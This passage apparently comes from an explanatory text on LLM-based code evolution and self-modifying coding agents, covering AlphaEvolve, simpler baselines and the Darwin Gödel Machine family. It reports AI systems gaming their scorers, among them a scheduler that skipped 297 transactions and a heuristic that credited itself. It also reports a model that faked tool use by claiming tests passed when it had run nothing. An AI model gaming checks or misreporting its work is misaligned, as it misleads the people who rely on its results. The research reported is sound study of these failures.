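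FunSearch also improved on a standard human-designed rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. Starting from best fit, FunSearch evolved a rule that does this only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise leaves a larger space that a later item can use. In simulations with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more.

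FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve programs of several hundred lines, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the language model in FunSearch made little use of information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and gives them more background, and it gets better results with better models.

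### Faster matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly when they train neural networks or draw graphics. The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. For 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer than 49 that worked on ordinary numbers and could also be applied to blocks, until AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48.

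| Matrices multiplied | Best method before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

In all, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. It relied heavily on gradient descent to find these methods. Novikov and colleagues started with a standard program that searches for multiplication methods this way, and AlphaEvolve rewrote it. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the program explore, and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the method towards whole or half numbers. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

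Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because the saving applies again at every level of blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels would save about 12%. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that the method had much practical value. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he pointed out that the published version multiplies complex numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones. For matrices of ordinary numbers, it would therefore need between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications, more than Strassen's 49.

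### Google's data centres and training code

The improvements to Google's own software have a clearer practical value. Each job in a data centre needs some processing power and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are wasted. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using to choose between machines, and evolved this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

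Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose the job would use half of each on one machine, but 90% of the free processing power and 10% of the free memory on another. The first machine scores −3 and the second about −10.1, so the job goes to the first, which still has room for other jobs of the same kind.

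Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it throughout Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. They chose it over a system trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand and repair. The rule is a short formula, so Jurvetson's complaint that evolved systems are mysterious does not apply to it.

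AlphaEvolve also improved a program that divides large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. Its rule for choosing the pieces made the program 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and shortened the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days, while this kind of work used to take engineers several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary parts from a chip circuit, but other design software found the same saving independently.

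AlphaEvolve improved on code that experts had already optimized and Google was using, whereas AutoML-Zero beat a weak baseline. AlphaEvolve's results are some of the best evidence that evolutionary search can beat skilled human designers at a practical task. But the designers supplied the code it started from and, for the scheduling rule, a simulator of Google's data centres to score candidates.

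### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on about 75% of the mathematical problems they tested and improved them on about 20%. Davis objected that they described only the problems where it set records, and did not report how much human time or how many attempts those records took.

A larger study answered part of this objection by reporting the failures too. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), among them the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It equalled the best known result in most cases, improved it in several, and fell short in others. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, and the team thought traditional methods would have taken significantly longer. They also thought experts could probably have matched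 some of the improvements with ordinary computation.

On one problem, a cheap language model beat the previous record for a few dollars. It needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times more per token (a word or part of a word), so it cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate solutions. Using only the best model was sometimes worse than adding a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

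Expert advice made a large difference, for example in the search for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. In a Nikodym set, every point in the plane has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it. Ignoring constant factors, this is an increase from about 94,000 points to about a million when q is 101².

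The mathematicians also got ideas from AlphaEvolve. It produced a promising but complicated Nikodym set in three dimensions, which they simplified by hand into a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best.

The scorer needed as much care as it did in Thompson's circuit experiment. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders so that the search could improve gradually. Counting the touching pairs would have given it little guidance. AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in scorers. For example, some scorers tested only separate points to check that a function was positive, so it could be negative between them.

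Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to find. They do not recommend it for problems that need a new, deep insight.

### Uses in 2026 and records since beaten

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also describes uses outside the company. FM Logistic, a delivery company, used it to find routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous, heavily optimized ones. AlphaEvolve also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On electricity grid problems, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies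 AlphaEvolve to a form of encryption that lets computers process data without decrypting it.

These results also took human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours per problem, but most of their problems came from published mathematics and already had a defined quantity to maximize or minimize. Someone with a practical problem may first have to work out what to measure.

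Other methods have since beaten some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records, usually by very little. AlphaEvolve packed 26 circles with radii adding up to 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, reached 2.63598. For a problem about spacing 16 points evenly in a plane, the best value fell from 12.88926 to 12.88923. *CodeEvolve* (2025), about another open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. These systems also use evolution, but a method that did not select for high scores beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing too, with 2.63590.

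### Simpler methods at the same price

That method comes from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which examined whether code evolution needs to be so complex. The study compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One was independent sampling, in which the language model writes up to 2,000 programs from the same prompt and the researchers keep the best.

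The other was a simple sequential method. The model writes 20 programs in each of ten rounds, then starts again. After the first round, each prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those in the previous round that ran successfully. The model can therefore build on earlier programs, but high-scoring programs are no more likely to be chosen than low-scoring ones.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert advice. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The table shows five of the problems. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

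| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

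Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so luck may have affected individual results. By average rank, ShinkaEvolve did slightly worse than the sequential method and better than independent sampling. The study could not test AlphaEvolve itself because its code is not public. The study's $20 searches fell well short on the kissing numbers, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and its search programs can start from the best arrangement found so far.

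Evolution helped in Novikov and colleagues' own test. When they replaced it with repeated requests to improve the same starting program, they got worse results on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers for the same computing budget.

Changing how a problem was set up could matter more than the choice of search. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The task is to find a function for which both stop being negative as close to zero as possible. AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, using functions built from four terms. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods now reached 0.3482 for the same $20, a further gain about twenty times as large as the one from search alone. None of the searches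 could have made this change, because the scorer accepted only functions with four terms.

Advice in the prompt can also make a search method look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve found its best result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints on circle packing, but in one of three with a plain prompt. Both simpler methods did worse with the same hints, probably because the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

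Gideoni and colleagues also tested programs that organize several calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. Every automated search chose a program whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions, largely because the chosen programs had scored well by luck on a small, noisy test. A simple human design, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, did better than all of them. Independent sampling of programs matched the human design only when the researchers retested the most promising programs more thoroughly.

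### How the number of runs changes the winner

Most papers on code evolution compare methods using one to three runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 runs of 200 rounds for each of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. The systems are OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for selecting parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes.

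Which system scored best depended on the number of runs. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the best expected score from a single run, 0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX. With 40 runs, EvoX was slightly ahead, 0.0352 to 0.0350. On Cloudcast, which involves sending data cheaply between data centres, EvoX was last with one run and first with 40. Some systems' results vary more, which is a disadvantage in a single run but helps when a researcher can keep the best of 40.

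More rounds did not always help. On a database transaction scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with about 40 rounds per run, and using the rest of the budget for new runs helped more than continuing old ones.

### The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions

AdaEvolve also seemed to have an enormous lead on the scheduling task. Each program had to order three sets of 100 transactions so that the database would finish them quickly. The score was

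1,000,000/(1 + total time)

EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions in 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program took 46 units and scored 21,277, almost five times as much, but it scheduled just one transaction from each of the three sets and left out the other 297.

The scorer checked that the program's list contained no invalid or repeated transactions, but not that it included every transaction. GenProg's sorting program, which always returned an empty list, exploited the same kind of gap. OpenEvolve's best program did so less obviously, leaving out about 45 transactions from one set and scoring 4,973. EvoX ranked last by the official score, although it was the only system whose best program included every transaction.

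Running the search more often makes such exploits more likely to win. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, or 5%, found the extreme version. At that rate, the chance that at least one run finds it is 14% with three runs and 87% with 40. Selection then spreads the exploit within a run. The same team reported in a second paper the following month that, in the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

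### Comparing evolution and sampling at equal cost

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined another problem with published comparisons. Researchers usually let evolution and independent sampling produce the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, so it is much longer than a prompt that only describes the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues found that each evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. Evolution therefore gets about six times as many tokens when both methods produce the same number of programs.

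They compared the methods again with equal numbers of tokens, after removing scorer exploits. With GPT-5 mini, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and in one of those 12 it was slightly lower. In the other three combinations, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution's best score was 23% to 28% higher. The table gives the range across the three evolutionary systems, including results with two other language models.

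| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | Not tested |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | Not tested |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | Not tested | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | Not tested | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM (scheduling language-model servers) | 0% | Not tested | 6% to 15% |

Oved and colleagues describe the GPT-5 mini margins as lower bounds. They had too few independent samples to compare the two methods beyond about a fifth of the computation in their evolutionary runs. By that point, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still making progress, so a larger budget would probably have increased evolution's lead.

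Evolution's average lead was 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 7% with GPT-5 mini, and it did best on Cloudcast, where it had gained almost nothing before. The benefit of evolution therefore depends on the language model as well as the task. All three models are small and date from 2025, so evolution's lead may be different with the strongest models of late 2026.

Counting tokens also changed the result less than the paper's title suggests. With exploits removed, evolution's average lead with GPT-5 mini was only 9% when both methods produced the same number of programs, and giving sampling about six times as many attempts reduced it to 7%. Checking the winning programs had by far the largest effect. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve had appeared to score five times as high as sampling, but its lead fell to 2%.

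Small percentage improvements can matter in mathematics. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record beat the previous one by only 0.07%. If EvoX's best packing, at about 2.636, was 4% better than the best independent sample, that sample reached only about 2.53, a poor result by mathematicians' standards. Independent sampling reached 2.632 in Gideoni and colleagues' study with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a better model can achieve some of the same improvement without evolution.

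### Which tasks reward inheritance

Inheritance, or building new programs by editing earlier ones, is worthwhile when a good program takes many improvements to build and each one raises the score. Oved and colleagues think this explains the Heilbronn results, since editing a good program there keeps producing better ones. On the other four tasks, GPT-5 mini could write a program nearly as good from scratch at a fraction of the cost. Inheritance also mattered more in AutoML-Zero than in architecture search, because people had already removed most of the bad designs from architecture search. In code evolution, the language model's training can likewise rule out most bad programs.

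Gideoni and colleagues' tests on ten machine-learning competitions also favour inheritance. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a code evolution system built for such competitions, on only two of them, while the sequential method did so on six. The sequential method had no selection for high scores, so much of the benefit in these tests seems to come from showing the model earlier working programs, and less from choosing them carefully.

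Building on earlier programs adds little when a language model can write the whole solution in a single reply. With only 50 programs per method, both simpler methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems in designing rules for difficult optimization tasks. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's strict sequence of edits may have committed it to poor approaches too early, while independent sampling kept producing new ones.

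It is hard to know in advance which kind of task one has. Independent samples take little compute, so a sensible first step is to draw a few hundred and check that the best program actually performs the task. If new samples no longer improve the score but edits to the best program still do, evolution is probably worth the extra compute.

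## Programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve edits the programs people give it, but its own code stays as its engineers wrote it. A self-modifying system changes its own code, including parts that produce later changes. If one change makes the system better at finding the next, its improvements could build on one another faster than in an ordinary evolutionary search. Programmers have been trying to build such systems since the 1950s.

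### Two early attempts

Richard Friedberg described one of the first attempts in *A Learning Machine* (1958). He simulated a tiny computer, called Herman, whose program consisted of 64 instructions of 14 binary digits each. Every string of 14 digits was a valid instruction, so random changes could not produce an invalid one. A separate program, Learner, kept two alternative instructions for each of the 64 positions. When Herman solved a problem, Learner credited every instruction in use. When Herman failed, Learner swapped in an alternative or, occasionally, wrote a random new instruction.

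The problems were as simple as copying one digit from one place in memory to another, and Herman learned to solve some of them. But a follow-up paper in 1959 found that writing whole programs at random was faster than Herman's learning. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky estimated that Herman took about a thousand times as long.

Learner scored each instruction separately, although an instruction's value depended on the other 63. Minsky also observed that a small change to a program usually has either no effect or a very large one, so there are few small gains to accumulate. Learner never changed, so Herman could not get better at learning.

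Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying extreme versions of a design that does well. Lenat wrote the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so one heuristic could alter another. Eurisko's best-known success was winning a 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players design fleets within a budget. It won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat reviewed the results between runs and removed bad ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%.

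Eurisko also produced an early example of a heuristic exploiting its scorer. The program rated each heuristic by the valuable discoveries it had contributed to, and one heuristic rose to the top by adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive heuristics by hand. Eurisko had no dependable way to tell which of its changes had helped.

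### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that works on its task while searching for mathematical proofs about its own code. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program, its surroundings and the goal, which is a quantity to maximise. The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that doing so now gives a higher expected total of that quantity than letting the old code continue searching.

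The old code might find a better change later, so the proof has to compare making the rewrite now with continuing to search. This is why Schmidhuber can call each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms, whereas an evolutionary search may accept a small gain that leads to a local optimum. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine may also rewrite how it looks for proofs.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets one limit on this design. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will miss some helpful changes because it can't prove that they help. A much greater obstacle in practice is the lack of axioms for predicting what a change will do. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code with a language model. The tool might help, or it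 might confuse the model, depending on the model's training and the task. Nobody can currently derive the answer from axioms, but researchers can add the tool and count how many tasks the program solves.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, who wrote *AI-GAs*, therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Changing an agent is a coding task, so they assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing itself.

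The first agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of test tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. Every agent has a nonzero chance of being chosen. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of them but has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to choose it as the first agent.

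A second language model then reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the system tests this copy, the child, on 10 tasks. The system discards children that can no longer edit code, since they could not continue the process. It tests the rest on 50 more tasks, and the most promising on a further 140. All the children that can still edit code go into the archive, including those that score worse than their parents.

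Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix problems reported in real software projects by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot is a set of exercises in six programming languages. After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

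The Polyglot figures cover the full set of exercises. On the 50 exercises that guided the search, the gain was larger, from 14.0% to 38.0%, so about a third of that apparent improvement did not carry over to the full set. There is no similar check on the SWE-bench figure, because it comes from tasks that also guided the search.

The best agents could edit a chosen passage instead of replacing a whole file, and could attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best attempt. Human designers already used such techniques. On SWE-bench, these agents roughly matched the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but the best commercial agents did better. On Polyglot, they beat Aider, which people had been improving for a year.

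To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

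Without an archive, one bad change could spoil every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. In the full run, the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two agents that scored worse than their parents, much as the line that led to EQU in Avida included harmful mutations.

The third row shows the system without self-modification. The first agent made every change, which made the system an ordinary code evolution search, and it still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents make the changes added the other 11. Some of those 11 points may be due to extra computation or luck, because the full run cost more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on this version, and each SWE-bench figure comes from a single run. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave consistent results, averaging 40.7%.

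The improvements evolved on SWE-bench carried over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The evolved agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the starting agent's share, although Polyglot had not been used in its evolution. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained barely a point when it used either Claude model, which is poor evidence of general improvement.

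SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value as a test. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of its problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws matter less for comparing two agents that use the same model than for comparing scores across models or years. Agents built on newer models also score far higher than the earlier evolved agents. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unevolved agent built around Claude Opus 4.8 solves 82.0% of the same benchmark, and that evolving the agent's code raised the score only to 83.8%. Most of the progress since the Darwin Gödel Machine has therefore come from better models, which gradient descent produced, and comparatively little from evolving the code around them.

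### Why the best agent may be a poor parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) tested whether high-scoring agents have the best descendants. They compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a similar system that always builds on its best agent, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot.

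An agent that codes well can still produce descendants that improve little. This weakens the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a change that raises an agent's test score may do little for its ability to improve itself.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the whole family it has founded, including the agent itself:

rating = tests passed by the family / tests taken by the family

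Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 14 of 40. Its family's rating is 20/50, or 40%. A second agent passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 30 of 40, for a rating of 68%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would give the first agent the higher performance weight. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on the second, but it chooses partly at random so that families with few tests still get a chance.

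These ratings predicted the best descendant's score much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, after Wang and colleagues excluded the results most closely tied to the answer. Each method produced its own family tree, though, so the correlations come from different sets of agents. A family's record also provides no information about an agent that has no descendants yet.

Starting from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 34. With the same number of tests, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 32 and SICA, which broke down partway through, reached 30. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in computing time is more convincing than its two-task lead. It took 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it could stop testing an unpromising agent early and partly because it ran many steps in parallel.

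In a longer run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested this agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that it had not practised on. It solved 40.1% of them, while the agent it had started from solved 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading human design, solved 39.6% with the same language model, one task fewer than the evolved agent. So the search improved the agent's general ability and matched good human engineering without clearly surpassing it.

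### Hyperagents

Another way around the problem is to let the system directly improve how it makes changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not fully do this, because people had written the step that diagnosed failures and decided what to change. That step also suited only coding. Getting better at writing poetry, for instance, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent changes the code of either agent, including its own. The meta agent's initial instruction was just to modify any part of the code. It had access to the results of earlier agents and the number of rounds remaining. The archive and the choice of parents worked much as before.

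On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one. Its full-set score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, though the starting agent was weaker than in the earlier study. The more important tests were outside coding. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules by which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on tasks the search had not used.

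| Method | Paper decisions predicted correctly | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by people | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes all the changes | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 71% | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 63% | 0.348 |

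The rise from 0% to 71% is less dramatic than it looks because part of it came from learning to give answers in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The starting agent scored nothing because it did not use that format, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of such decisions right. The versions without self-modification or an archive scored zero, which shows that most of those runs did not learn even the format.

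The comparison with the human-adapted version is fairer. Hyperagents did better on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the system replaced some human engineering without clearly improving on it. On the robot task, it almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the human-adapted version often got stuck at the local optimum of standing tall.

Some of the changes altered how the system improved itself. Without being asked, it wrote code to record the scores of successive agents and to store its own conclusions. In one run, it noted that agent 55 had judged papers too harshly and that agent 64 was better balanced. It also noted that a later change had gone too far, producing an agent that accepted 94% of papers. It then planned a version that would combine the strengths of agents 55 and 64. Biological evolution keeps no record of why mutations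 failed, so the search has gained some of the advantages of Turing's experimenter.

To test whether such improvements were general, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They allowed 50 rounds and kept the meta agent unchanged, so that the result would measure the skill it had already acquired. Accuracy rose from 0% to 63% when they moved both the evolved meta agent and the evolved task agent. It was 62% when they moved only the meta agent, 10% when they moved only the task agent, and 0% when they started afresh. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine brought no benefit.

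This is good evidence that the system had learned something reusable about making changes, although here too the starting agents failed at the answer format. The advantage mostly disappeared after 200 rounds in which the meta agent could keep changing. The evolved starting point led to 64% and the ordinary one to 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience from earlier tasks seems to have saved time more than it raised the level the system could eventually reach.

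Starting from a good human design helped more. Zhang and colleagues gave the system ProofAutoGrader, a program people wrote for this task, and the system raised the program's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### What people still decided

None of these systems could rewrite everything that determined its progress.

| System | What it could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
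| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's instructions, tools and working methods | The language model, the tests, the diagnosis step, the archive and the rule for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code, including the part that makes changes | The language model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |

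The language model matters most, because it supplies nearly all the programming knowledge in these systems. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this to future work because of the cost.

People also improved the starting point between experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine had to evolve a way to replace a passage within a file, while the first hyperagent started with a tool for it.

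In a side experiment, *Hyperagents* let the system change its rule for choosing parent agents, which was initially random. The system soon wrote versions of a well-known method that balances choosing high-scoring agents against choosing rarely tried ones. The average score on the two non-coding tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's own rules and 0.532 with a rule designed by people. The differences were not statistically significant, but these results give no evidence that the system's rules were better than the human-designed one.

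It is harder to let a system rewrite its own tests, since it could then give itself full marks. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that also rates agents by their descendants, and it too uses a frozen evaluator for scoring.

Hopes for self-modifying systems rest largely on acceleration, in which each improvement makes the next come sooner. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish acceleration. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the set of tasks never changed. The paper also measured progress in rounds, and an evolved agent may use more computation per round than its ancestors did, so growing gains per round would not alone have shown that the system was making better use of its resources.

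### Improvements that do not carry over

A self-modifying system tests itself repeatedly on the same tasks, so it may learn their peculiarities instead of a better way of working. In 2026, Xia and colleagues measured this overfitting by evolving an agent's harness, meaning all the code and instructions around its language model, on 120 legal tasks. They then tested it on 40 new legal tasks and three other benchmarks of office and professional work.

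| Harness | Practised tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evolution | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| After ordinary evolution | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| After restricted evolution | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Ordinary evolution raised the agent's score by 3.4 points on the tasks it practised but by only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, and it more than doubled the amount of text the model had to process. Two of the four earlier methods that Xia and colleagues tried left the agent worse on those other benchmarks than when it started.

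To fix this, they restricted both the changes and the selection. Early rounds could combine several changes, but later ones had to make fewer, which made it easier to tell what had helped. A separate language model rejected any change that referred to particular test tasks. To replace the current version, a candidate had to score no worse than the previous best, allowing for random variation. If it used more tokens, its gain had to be large enough to justify them. The system also marked for removal any parts that had stopped helping. With these rules, scores were 2.3 points lower on the practised tasks and 3.3 points higher on the other benchmarks. The rules also increased the human share of the design, since people had to anticipate how the search was likely to go wrong.

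Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) improved agents on one set of tasks and then introduced a second. GEPA, which evolves an agent's instructions, did well on the first set, but the instructions it evolved carried over weakly or even made performance worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports better transfer for agents descended from AIDE, the system that competed in machine-learning contests. Some of their largest gains came on a weather-forecasting benchmark unlike anything they had practised on. Overfitting is therefore a common risk of this kind of search, but not inevitable.

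### Does selection produce what designers want?

A scorer exploit is a more serious failure than overfitting, because an overfitted agent still does the task it practised. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced one such exploit. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes faked tool use, for example by writing that a set of tests had all passed when it had run nothing. Zhang, Hu and their colleagues set the system to fix this. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the scorer counted it as faking.

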